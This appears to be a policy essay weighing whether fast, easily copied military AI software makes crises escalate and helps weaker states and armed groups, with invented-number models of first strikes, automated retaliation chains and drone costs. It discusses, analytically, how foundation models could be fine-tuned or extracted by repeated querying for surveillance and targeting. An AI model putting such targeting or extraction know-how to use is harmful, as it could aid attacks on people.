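# Speed and Spread of Military AI Software: Escalation Risk and the Power of Weaker Actors

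## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Military AI software does tasks that once needed a person's judgement. It may pick out a tank in a video feed, rank a list of targets, steer a drone through its last seconds of flight, or look for a way into an enemy's computer network. Some runs at headquarters as a *decision-support system*, which proposes targets, assessments or courses of action for a person to approve or reject. Some runs inside weapons, including *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person.

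Some weapons have had this ability for decades, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Its examples are the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on US warships, the Army's Patriot missile batteries, and Harpy-class loitering munitions (drones that wait in the air for a target, in Harpy's case an enemy radar). More recently, software has become able to take on a wider range of tasks, and more buyers can afford it. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he gave both speed and low cost as reasons. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he told troops, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He also credited cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing with the spread of low-cost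 precision strike.

Critics of military AI start from the same two observations and draw darker conclusions.

### Speed and spread, step by step

The strongest form of the speed claim is that once both sides rely on automated systems, crises that people would have contained will grow, because the machines set the pace and people no longer get the chance to spot a false alarm or decide that a provocation is not worth a war. The extreme case is a *flash war*, a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can intervene.

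That claim contains three assertions. The first is that machines act faster than people. Hardly anyone disputes this for a single task, but a war is a long chain of tasks. Software can classify a radar contact in milliseconds, while the forces that respond may still wait hours for fuel or orders. The useful measurement is the time from first detection to attack, with and without the software.

Next, people lose the chance to intervene, though this does not follow from speed alone, because people can decide in advance. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* describes how the captain of an Aegis ship chooses, at human speed, among prepared sets of rules for different threats. The system then works within the chosen set, without the captain approving every interception. Whether that counts as control depends on how well the rules fit the situations that arise. People may also have time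 to object and not use it, which can happen through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The last assertion, that more escalation results, has to be tested against the record of people, who also misread radar screens and act in anger. Scale matters too, because a mistaken shot is an incident, and most incidents do not become wars. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, with few historical examples of wars that began without policymakers' authorisation. Anyone who accepts the speed claim therefore has to explain either how machines could keep fighting without that authorisation or how fast-moving incidents would push leaders into giving it.

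The spread claim concerns *diffusion*, the movement of a military technology, and of the ability to use it, from its first users to others. In its strong form, the claim is that software that took a rich state years to develop costs almost nothing to copy, so others will steal, buy or download it, and small states and armed groups will then have means of attack that only large powers once had.

The claim that the spread of military AI software strengthens weaker actors depends on three steps. First, they must obtain a copy of the software. Second, they must be able to use it, which requires aircraft to run it on and people who can make it work. Third, they must gain relative to their rivals, a step that enthusiasts tend to skip. A small state that doubles the accuracy of its drones improves its position only if its stronger neighbour has not done the same with ten times as many. Evidence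 that armed groups have the software therefore supports the first step and perhaps the second, but leaves the third open.

### Who fires: one missile battery, several settings

Arguments about speed usually depend on the person's role in decisions to attack. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a *human on the loop*, the system attacks unless a person stops it. Patriot, the US Army's air- and missile-defence system, can work either way, depending on how a switch is set.

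CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* sets out the Patriot's operating modes beside the equivalent Aegis modes. In the most manual mode, when a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, an operator looks at its position, speed and electronic signals and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks the threats, but the battery fires only if the operator authorises it, which puts the operator "in the loop". In automatic mode, the battery fires at whatever meets the preset criteria unless the operator halts it, which puts the operator "on the loop". The Army wants automatic mode because the engagement of a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for direct human participation at each stage, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years.

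People also speak of a human "out of the loop". In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre illustrates this by imagining a crew that sets an Aegis ship to fully automatic, points it at the enemy's coast, and gets off. He acknowledges that Aegis and Patriot crews have had accidents, but says they were present and could take back control at once.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs US practice, defines these categories a little differently. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end the engagement. The wider category of autonomous weapon includes both supervised and unsupervised systems, so an on-the-loop Patriot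 belongs to it. *Terminal guidance*, software that steers a drone or missile to its target in the last part of its flight, often after the radio link is lost, counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target. A particular formation of tanks counts as a choice of target under the directive, but "any tank of this model" does not. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

These definitions may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*), and the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the term "autonomous weapons" already lacks a settled meaning, partly because the category depends on policy as much as engineering.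 Its example is the Altius drone, which the manufacturer, Anduril, has marketed as a weapon with an operator on the loop, although its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack.

The position of the switch also does not determine how much a person controls. Hawley warns that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the mode. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) would drop the loop vocabulary for a related reason. He thinks we should ask how, and how far, people keep control of a process, which a diagram of where they sit does not show. The vocabulary is too common to avoid, but "in the loop" describes a procedure and does not guarantee that the person following it is paying attention.

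### Escalation and the two kinds of stability

*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The two sides may set the threshold for significance in different places. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a monograph from the research institute RAND, distinguishes three ways of crossing it.

*Deliberate escalation* is intended, either to avoid defeat or to send a warning, as when an army that is losing a border battle starts to bomb depots far behind the front. *Inadvertent escalation* comes from a deliberate act that the attacker did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. For example, an air force might destroy radars to protect its own pilots, not knowing that the enemy relies on the same radars for warning of a nuclear attack. *Accidental escalation* comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, as when a crew bombs the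 wrong building or strays over a frontier. Deterrence works against deliberate escalation, clear statements about thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training and firm rules of engagement against accidental escalation.

Automated weapons fit this scheme imperfectly. Suppose a commander switches a battery to automatic and it shoots down an airliner. The commander intended the setting but not the shot, so any resulting escalation is accidental. If the battery instead shoots down the reconnaissance drone it was meant to hit, and the other side treats the loss as an act of war, the escalation is inadvertent. The speed claim mostly concerns these two kinds of escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* starts from the near-axiom that people, not weapons, escalate, but adds that a force with more speed, range and lethality will cross thresholds faster.

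Stability also has two forms, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) takes from Cold War usage. The first, *crisis stability*, means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads reduced it because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground. Each side therefore had reason to fear a first strike and to launch on warning, with only 10 to 30 minutes before the warheads arrived. The usual remedy is a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which removes most of the gain from striking first.

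*Arms-race stability* is a condition in which neither side feels pressed to build up its forces for fear of falling behind. The standard worry is missile defence. One side builds interceptors, the other adds missiles to get past them, and the first adds more interceptors, all of which can happen without a crisis. The two forms of stability affect each other, but not always in the same direction. Altmann and Sauer cite nuclear submarines as a case where fear of a first strike fed the arms race. But a submarine that the enemy cannot find is also about the best second-strike weapon, so buying one could speed up the arms race while making a crisis more stable.

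### What there is to copy

"AI software" is a loose term for several things, and the spread claim holds far better for some than for others. One of them is the software that lets a small attack drone keep flying at a tank after jamming cuts its radio link.

| Part | What it does in the drone | What a second copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the example images from which developers built the recognition software | Almost nothing to duplicate; new targets need new footage |
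| Trained model | Turns the camera picture into an estimate of what is there and where | Almost nothing |
| Code | Turns that estimate into steering commands and sets the conditions for attack | Almost nothing to duplicate; some work to fit another airframe |
| Computing hardware | Runs the model and the code on board | Another chip for every drone |
| Sensors | Provide the picture | Another camera or thermal imager for every drone |
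| Links | Connect drone and operator until the final approach | More radios, and constant work against jamming |

In older automation, programmers wrote the rules, such as treating an object as a missile if it was fast and low enough. In machine learning, developers run an algorithm over many examples until it finds patterns that separate one thing from another. The result is a trained model, a file of numbers called parameters. The model is only as good as the examples, and any copy of it has the same blind spots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of software for detecting a nuclear attack, which developers would have to train on simulated data because there is no large set of real attacks to learn from.

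An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose developers publish its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and alter it without stealing it. Other models can be stolen, and Altmann and Sauer call software "effortlessly copied" and note how exposed it is to theft over computer networks. They concede that sensors and weapon packages largely determine what a system can do, but argue that hardware is getting cheaper too. They cite lidar, the laser sensor in self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. This is a good argument about price, but a group that wants a thousand drones must still buy a thousand of everything in the lower half of the table, including sensors, as well as airframes and explosives.

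### How the claims could meet

Altmann and Sauer expect automated escalation only where both sides have autonomous weapons. If so, the spread of these weapons would increase the risk from their speed, because *n* actors who have them form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in which such escalation is possible. By Altmann and Sauer's count, the number of countries developing remotely controlled armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. If all ten made their drones autonomous, there would be 45 possible pairs, compared with one for two countries.

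The formula gives only an upper limit on the number of pairs that matter. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less human control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, which makes 3,916 pairs. One of these is Brazil and Japan, which are unlikely to fight each other. Air-defence batteries also do not shoot at each other. A pair matters if the two owners are in a dispute and each system can treat the other's movements as an attack. Within such pairs, late adopters may field cruder and less reliable copies, which would increase the risk of escalation. But cheap defensive drones could make a weak state harder to invade, and so remove a reason for the crisis.

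### What could count as evidence

There is almost no direct evidence on the most serious version of the speed claim. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent for an empirical assessment. The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind is useful for assessing different steps in the argument.

Past accidents with automated systems can prove that a failure is possible and show how crew and machine produced it together. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody publishes a full count of the hours without accidents. Experiments and wargames with people can isolate a cause, since the organisers change one thing and hold the others constant, but the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times with language models as the players, but the results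 describe only those models under those instructions, and a government might never give those models such a role.

Current wars are the best source of evidence on whether an actor that copies software can use it and gain by it, because they involve real weapons and opponents who adapt. But many interested parties exaggerate or conceal what happened, and a battle's outcome has too many causes for anyone to credit the software with confidence. Cyber operations come closest to a pure test of copying because there is no airframe to buy, though for the same reason their lessons may not apply to drones. Government budgets, directives and treaty votes are evidence of what states fear and whether they are racing, but only weak evidence that the fear is correct, since governments can race on a mistaken belief.

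## The argument that machine speed makes crises harder to control

Writers who argue that machine speed makes crises harder to control describe several ways faster machines could turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a nuclear one. Leaders who fear a quick defeat may strike first. Automated systems may react to each other's moves before anyone stops them. Governments may run out of time to signal, and nuclear commanders may loosen the controls on launch. Much of this reasoning comes from Cold War strategy, and simple arithmetic helps show where it holds and where it needs extra assumptions.

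*Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* examines two properties of autonomous weapons: they may operate faster, and they may leave people with less control over battlefield choices. A weapon can have one property without the other. A flash war requires both, but speed alone can make a country fear a quick defeat. Even a general who approves every shot can worry that the enemy's machines will win the war within hours.

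### Striking first for fear of losing quickly

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the military analyst Burgess Laird describes the worry that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed may expect a sudden attack that would leave it too weak to reply, and so feel pressed to attack first. Once a war has begun, the same fear could lead the state to escalate, possibly to the use of nuclear weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that a government that falls behind the pace of battle may not be able to tell that defeat is close.

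The economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Neither side wants a war, but each may attack because it thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way.

A small model shows what speed changes. Let peace cost a government 0, striking first cost *a*, suffering the first strike cost *b*, and a simultaneous attack cost *c*. If the government believes that the other side will attack with probability *p*, striking costs it (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc* on average, and waiting costs it *pb*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

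*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

The right-hand side is how sure a government must be of an attack before it does better by attacking first. All the costs in this table are invented.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forces on both sides | 60 | 100 | 80 | 75% |
| Speed makes the first blow more decisive | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33% |
| Speed helps the defender instead | 60 | 85 | 80 | 92% |
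| Either side can retaliate whatever happens | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95% |

With slow forces, a side that strikes first still suffers heavy retaliation, so each side should wait unless it is at least 75% sure that the other will attack. If speed lets the first strike destroy most of the victim's retaliatory forces, the attacker loses only 20, and the threshold falls to 33%. A leader who has no idea what the other side will do, and so puts the chance of an attack at 50%, would wait in the first case and attack in the second.

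Mutual fear of attack increases the danger. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival has already decided on war. If its threshold for striking first is a 33% chance of attack, it should wait. But the rival faces the same costs and may attack out of fear. If that possibility adds 15 percentage points, the total is 35% and the government should strike, even though neither side has done anything but think about what the other might do. With a threshold of 75%, it should still wait.

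The third row of the table gives reason for caution about the whole argument. Speed also helps defenders, who can use it to intercept incoming weapons or get aircraft off the ground. Being struck first then does less harm, and the threshold rises. The speed claim therefore assumes that fast machines favour the attacker. Altmann and Sauer defend this assumption for swarms (large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements). They argue that a swarm can attack from many directions at once, is hard to stop, and is cheap enough to lose. They also think that small drones could kill political or military leaders, or damage antennas and sensors, so a first strike would do more harm than its explosive power suggests.

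Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, gives another reason why attackers might benefit. A force that relies on data networks for its speed is vulnerable if it loses them, so both sides have an incentive to attack the networks first. The faster army has more to gain from moving early and more to lose from moving second.

Johnson argues more broadly that technology affects the chance of war through what governments believe about it. He finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections, and that some fear it could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders less time to respond. In the model, a government that wrongly believes the second row applies will act as though it does. Exaggerated claims about a weapon could therefore be destabilising even if the weapon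 works badly.

However, leaders rarely seem to act on such fears. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter with the subtitle "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". Governments also have choices that the model leaves out, such as dispersing their aircraft or asking a third country to mediate. The speed claim predicts more than nervousness only if the threshold falls a long way and leaders believe that it has fallen.

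### Systems that answer each other

The flash-war argument assumes that machines have permission to fire. Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two countries have placed autonomous swarms close to each other. The control software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack by dodging or firing before the other side destroys the swarm. The apparent attack may be only sunlight that the software classifies as a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction. One swarm fires, the other fires back, and the fighting grows while officers are still trying to find out what happened.

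Proponents of this argument compare military AI with trading software, including its part in the 2010 "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange, where automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can suspend a battle between two armies in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the argument more strongly, saying that AI systems remove the human constraints on escalation that were built into traditional warfare, and that the result could be violence, whereas a market crash affects only money.

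"Remove" is too strong, because the constraints disappear only if somebody lets the machines fire without approval and also gives them a rule to answer force with more force. In another of Altmann and Sauer's examples, from April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. This took weeks, and either seller could have stepped in at any time, as one eventually did. The price rose because of the programs' rules for responding to each other, and it would still have risen, though more slowly, if they had run once a month.

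The same point applies to weapons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two automated weapons systems are exchanging fire, and people need 180 seconds to notice, understand what is happening and halt both systems. If the systems respond once every 9 seconds, 20 responses occur before the halt. If each response is 10% stronger than the last, the force grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If each is 10% weaker, the force shrinks to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its original level.

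| Time between responses | Responses in 180 seconds | Each 10% stronger | Each 10% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3 | 1.3 times | 0.73 times |
| 9 seconds | 20 | 6.7 times | 0.12 times |
| 4.5 seconds | 40 | 45 times | 0.015 times |

Faster responses magnify the effect of the rule. Doubling the speed under an escalating rule turns a serious clash into a battle 45 times the size of the first shot, provided the ammunition lasts. The clash ends sooner if the rule is a calming one.

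A country can't ensure that a crisis calms down just by programming its own system to respond with less force than it received. If one country's system answers with 20% less force and the other's with 20% more, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and the fighting slowly dies down. If the second system answers with 30% more, the product is 1.04, and the fighting grows. Each government knows only its own system's percentage, and the two systems don't interact until the crisis, which is why Altmann and Sauer think testing can't settle in advance whether the fighting would grow.

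Horowitz objects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that many such scenarios assume that armed forces would be strangely careless. Militaries want weapons that work, leaders want to avoid tying their hands, and the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, saying that the risk of machines rapidly killing their own side gives armies a reason to keep people involved. But they also quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. Work added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider, so the fear of losing could weaken a military's commitment to human control.

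In the example so far, each shot lands at once. Now suppose that the weapons take 600 seconds to arrive and that each system fires back only after a hit. People who need 180 seconds to step in have 420 seconds to spare before the first reply. They may be unable to stop the weapon already in the air, but they can stop any later shots.

They lose this margin if the system reacts to launches instead of hits. It could then fire 20 salvos in the first 180 seconds, all still in flight when people take control. Travel time is useful only if the rule allows people to use it, and it is most useful if they can recall the weapon. Horowitz and colleagues give the extreme example of Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed torpedo also called Poseidon. At 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. That is plenty of time to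 negotiate an end to a war, but if Moscow could not recall the torpedo, its diplomats would be negotiating with a nuclear strike on the way.

These conditions limit where a flash war is plausible. Two swarms a few kilometres apart, or two programs fighting over a computer network, could exchange many moves before anyone reacted. That would not be possible between two countries whose bombers take several hours to reach each other, unless they had also automated the decision to launch.

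### Less time to signal and to think

Governments use military moves to send messages during a crisis. One may pull back its ships to show it wants a pause, or send more to show it will not give way. The other side needs time to notice the move, debate what it means, and reply. RAND expects machine-speed fighting to use up much of that time. Its commentary borrows political scientist Alexander George's idea that military effectiveness and political control conflict. Commanders want to act faster than the enemy can decide, which was a clear advantage against Iraq or Serbia. But a nuclear-armed enemy that can't keep up may resort to the weapons it can still use, including nuclear ones.

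Machines may also misread the messages. If one side halves its drone attacks as an offer to pause, the other side's weapons, if programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, could treat the lull as an opening and attack harder. RAND also suggests that automated systems might classify a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent attack. People make both mistakes too, but they can call someone to ask what an action means.

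Even people may disagree about how serious a move is. Johnson uses the strategist Herman Kahn's image of escalation as a ladder, with 44 rungs from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. Two governments can manage a crisis more easily if they roughly agree on which rung they are on, but new weapons have no settled place on the ladder. For example, an intrusion into a command network that handles both conventional and nuclear forces might look like routine spying to the country that carries it out and like the start of a disarming strike to its target. Johnson argues that AI could add rungs like this and shortcuts between rungs.

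Software is also hard to show to an opponent. If a drone fires by mistake, its owner will want to say so quickly, but the other side can't tell whether a person gave the order. A government that hopes to deter attacks on its territory by announcing that any attack will trigger automatic retaliation faces the same problem. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer turn.

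Faster machines can also give leaders more time, which is probably the best objection to the argument about lost time. In a hypothetical attack that arrives in ten minutes, if operators need four minutes to detect and confirm it and three to pass on an order, leaders have three minutes to decide. Software that halves the first two figures gives them six and a half. Horowitz and colleagues add that automated analysis could help leaders follow an opponent's forces almost as they move. Leaders could then see that no surprise attack was coming, and an opponent who knew it was being tracked would have less reason to try one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a related point using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation. Time pressure pushes people towards intuition, and earlier detection could leave room for deliberation.

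How much faster processing helps depends on the quality of the information. In the late Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States, so that Soviet leaders would know when they needed to strike first to stop the Americans from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that fitted what the leaders already believed, so the program's output reinforced the leaders' fears. Faster processing would have produced the same distorted picture sooner. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, trusted the numbers too much.

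The effect of the extra minutes also depends on who gets them, because a president may use them to think while a commander may use them to attack earlier. If both sides make the same improvement, each has to plan for a faster opponent. Horowitz and colleagues note that some kinds of automation, such as reacting at machine speed, may be beneficial when one party adopts them but harmful when both do. Software that only detects and checks is safer in this respect than software that also shortens the time from warning to attack, although the two may share much of their code.

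### Pressure on nuclear command

A conventional war could also put pressure on nuclear forces, even if those forces contained no AI. A government that expects to lose its missiles, or the leaders who control them, can take steps to preserve its ability to retaliate. It can adopt *launch on warning*, firing when sensors report incoming missiles instead of waiting for them to land. It can *pre-delegate* authority, letting officers in the field fire without a new order from the capital. Horowitz and colleagues expect the fear of a very fast attack to make both measures more attractive, along with higher alert levels, more automated launch procedures and doctrines of striking first.

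In a hypothetical RAND example set around 2030, Russia has invaded the Baltic states. To drive out the invasion force, NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. But Russia's nuclear forces may depend on the same air-defence and command networks, and Moscow could read the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Its leaders might then consider using nuclear weapons while they still could. This would be inadvertent escalation by NATO.

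Johnson sees a similar danger in a war between the United States and China. American forces favour attacks on command and control, China keeps conventional and nuclear missile forces intermingled, and both countries prefer to use cyber weapons early. Machine speed is only part of the problem in these cases. A slow attack on a shared network would also be alarming, but the victim would have more time to work out its purpose and ask the attacker about it.

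Each precaution against a disarming strike removes a safeguard against error. Launch on warning means firing before an explosion has confirmed the attack, and warning systems do fail. In 1983, a Soviet officer whose screens showed incoming American missiles concluded that the warning was false. Pre-delegation increases the number of people who could make a mistake. If ten commanders each had an independent 1% chance of firing in error during a crisis (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%.

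The Soviet Union seems to have tried to escape this choice with a system called Perimeter. Accounts by former Soviet officers differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered full service. In the version that Horowitz and colleagues describe, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion, such as light, radiation and tremors. If the system detected one, it would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass authority to duty officers in a bunker. Those officers would decide whether to launch rockets that broadcast firing codes to the missile silos.

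According to the former officers, Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leadership itself, which would explain why Moscow kept a deterrent secret. Leaders who knew that retaliation would happen even after their deaths could wait when a warning was ambiguous. The automation was therefore meant to slow a decision down, but it also bypassed the normal chain of command and left the final choice to a few officers who might have had very little information.

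Similar trade-offs affect the missiles themselves. After the Cold War, the United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean, while Russia removed the targets from its own. Both could reportedly restore wartime targets in about ten seconds, which probably made leaders more comfortable with the arrangement. But the Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if they launch without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit the United States.

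Horowitz doubts that fast conventional wars would change nuclear decisions as much as the argument suggests. Nuclear planners have always expected to work under pressure, since most scenarios for using nuclear weapons begin with a conventional war going badly. A state that loses its army in two days instead of two months can still retaliate if its missiles survive, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear command systems overlap, and this covers the cases that worry RAND and Johnson most.

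### Why confidence in retaliation matters

Horowitz's own explanation, in his 2026 article, is that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to use AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. Automating early warning or launch offers speed and endurance but risks error and loss of control. A state that expects to lose its arsenal in the first hour may accept those risks, but a state whose submarines would survive a first strike has little reason to, because it gains almost nothing by responding ten minutes earlier.

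The last row of the first table describes such a state. When the victim can always retaliate, striking first is nearly as bad as being struck first, and the threshold is 95%.

Confidence also affects which errors a government fears. A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one, and making it more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues say that American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while their Chinese counterparts have worried more about missing a real attack, because they doubt that their warning systems would detect a sudden strike on their nuclear forces. A country whose weapons would survive an undetected attack can use a less sensitive system and take longer to examine the data.

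Some behaviour fits the argument. Senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI in the core of the nuclear system, and the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In 2016, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted the B-21 bomber, then in development, to have a crew on board, particularly for the nuclear mission. Horowitz expects countries that feel vulnerable to be more tempted by automation, and names North Korea and possibly Pakistan.

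Russia fits this argument less well. It has a huge nuclear arsenal, but it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness against the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means the number of warheads likely to survive is not enough to predict what a government will do. The argument also becomes circular if we infer a state's lack of confidence from its automation and then use that automation as evidence that the lack of confidence caused it.

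He adds that the type of regime also matters. Dictators often distrust their own officers, who might refuse an order or stage a coup. Dictators may dislike giving power to a machine, but software would let a few loyal people control more weapons, with fewer soldiers who could disobey. A dictator might therefore accept risks in automating nuclear forces for reasons unrelated to a foreign attack.

The danger also changes as people learn about a technology. Horowitz expects the greatest risk early on, when overconfidence makes automation bias most likely. After some disappointments, users may trust a system too little. He gives the example of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. In nuclear early warning, too little trust could mean ignoring a good system that has correctly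 identified a false alarm. Expectations should become more accurate with experience, though Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt about a system that reports missile attacks might be useful. This theory has not been tested in nuclear forces. A military could also return to an earlier stage whenever it replaced a familiar system with a new one.

The argument relies on states being confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and AI might reduce that confidence. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear arsenals easier to find and destroy. If software could track every mobile launcher and submarine, even a large arsenal might no longer guarantee retaliation.

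Horowitz and colleagues think this unlikely, because an attacker that finds a launcher must still track it, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves. Because a single surviving missile could destroy a city, the attacker must do this for all the launchers at almost the same moment, while the defender uses decoys and jamming. At sea, small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and radio works badly under water. An attacker that found a submarine in the open ocean would still need to track it until a ship or aircraft came within range, which can take hours or days.

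These obstacles make a successful disarming strike improbable, but a government may lose confidence in its arsenal's survival long before such a strike becomes possible. It can't inspect its opponent's tracking software, and it may be unwilling to rely on the limits of underwater radio for protection. If it adopts launch on warning or delegates launch authority in advance, its opponent faces a greater risk of a mistaken attack, however secure the opponent's own submarines are. Horowitz's argument is therefore more reassuring about what a confident state will do than about how safe that state will be in a crisis with a frightened one.

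## The argument that copied software helps weaker actors

The more easily military AI software spreads, the more governments and armed groups could end up facing each other with automated weapons. People who expect it to spread widely often contrast it with nuclear weapons, as Kreps does in *Democratizing Harm* (2021). Building a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of money, natural resources and scientific expertise, and states that have the technology have strong reasons to keep it from others.

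Kreps argues that neither obstacle applies to AI. Some of the algorithms are open source, so anyone can read, reuse and change them. Companies and universities do most of the development for civilian customers, so a few governments cannot hold it back. She puts projected US defence spending on AI research at $4 billion for 2020, compared with about $7.7 billion of global investment in self-driving vehicles alone. Commercial development also lowers prices. Only advanced militaries can afford fighter aircraft, but a much wider range of buyers can afford a hobby drone and use free recognition software. Kreps expects that a group would have to steal AI that armed forces develop themselves, or build a relationship with one of the main producers.

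Copying AI software gives a group less power than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city by itself, whereas Kreps describes AI as an enabling technology, one that multiplies the effect of something else. Excellent software can therefore make a group's two drones more effective, but it doesn't give the group more drones.

### Surveillance and targeting without an arms purchase

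Some uses of copied software don't require a weapon. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) examines foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It argues that policymakers have worried too much about whether these models could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about their use for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets.

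Developers train commercial models partly on personal information, which they scrape from the internet or buy from data brokers. Information that helps companies target advertisements can also help an army find people. An adversary could use such a model through an ordinary account or fine-tune it (train it further) on its own data. Neither would require buying anything that looks like a weapon, so other governments might never notice.

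Khlaaf and her co-authors doubt that the usual controls would prevent this. The US executive order then in force required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no existing model reached that threshold, and the threshold did not apply to narrow military models, which can be better at a particular task. Keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it either, because an outsider can query the model many times and train a new one on the answers.

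This argument is stronger on controls than on what weaker actors can do. The foundation-model uses that Khlaaf and colleagues describe are mostly proposals and sales pitches to the US military, and the Israeli targeting systems they cite as a warning are not foundation models. They also say that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. A copied model might help a group sort public posts about a nearby garrison, but the group would probably need its own pictures for the model to recognise the garrison's vehicles from the air. The quality of a freely copied model also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

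### What copying saves

Copying software saves a force the cost of developing it. In a hypothetical case where guidance software costs $10 million to develop and each drone costs $700, a force that develops its own software for *N* drones pays 700 + 10,000,000/*N* dollars per drone, while a force that copies the software pays $700.

| Drones in the force | Cost per drone if it develops the software | Cost per drone if it copies | Share of the total bill that copying saves |
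|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,700 | $700 | 93% |
| 10,000 | $1,700 | $700 | 59% |
| 100,000 | $800 | $700 | 12.5% |

Copying the software saves every force the same $10 million, which is nearly all of the smallest force's $10.7 million budget but only an eighth of the largest force's $80 million. The smallest force could have 1,000 drones if it developed the software or about 15,300 if it copied it. The largest force would go from 100,000 drones to about 114,300. If both copied, the largest force would have about 7.5 times as many drones as the smallest instead of 100 times as many, which matches the ratio of their budgets.

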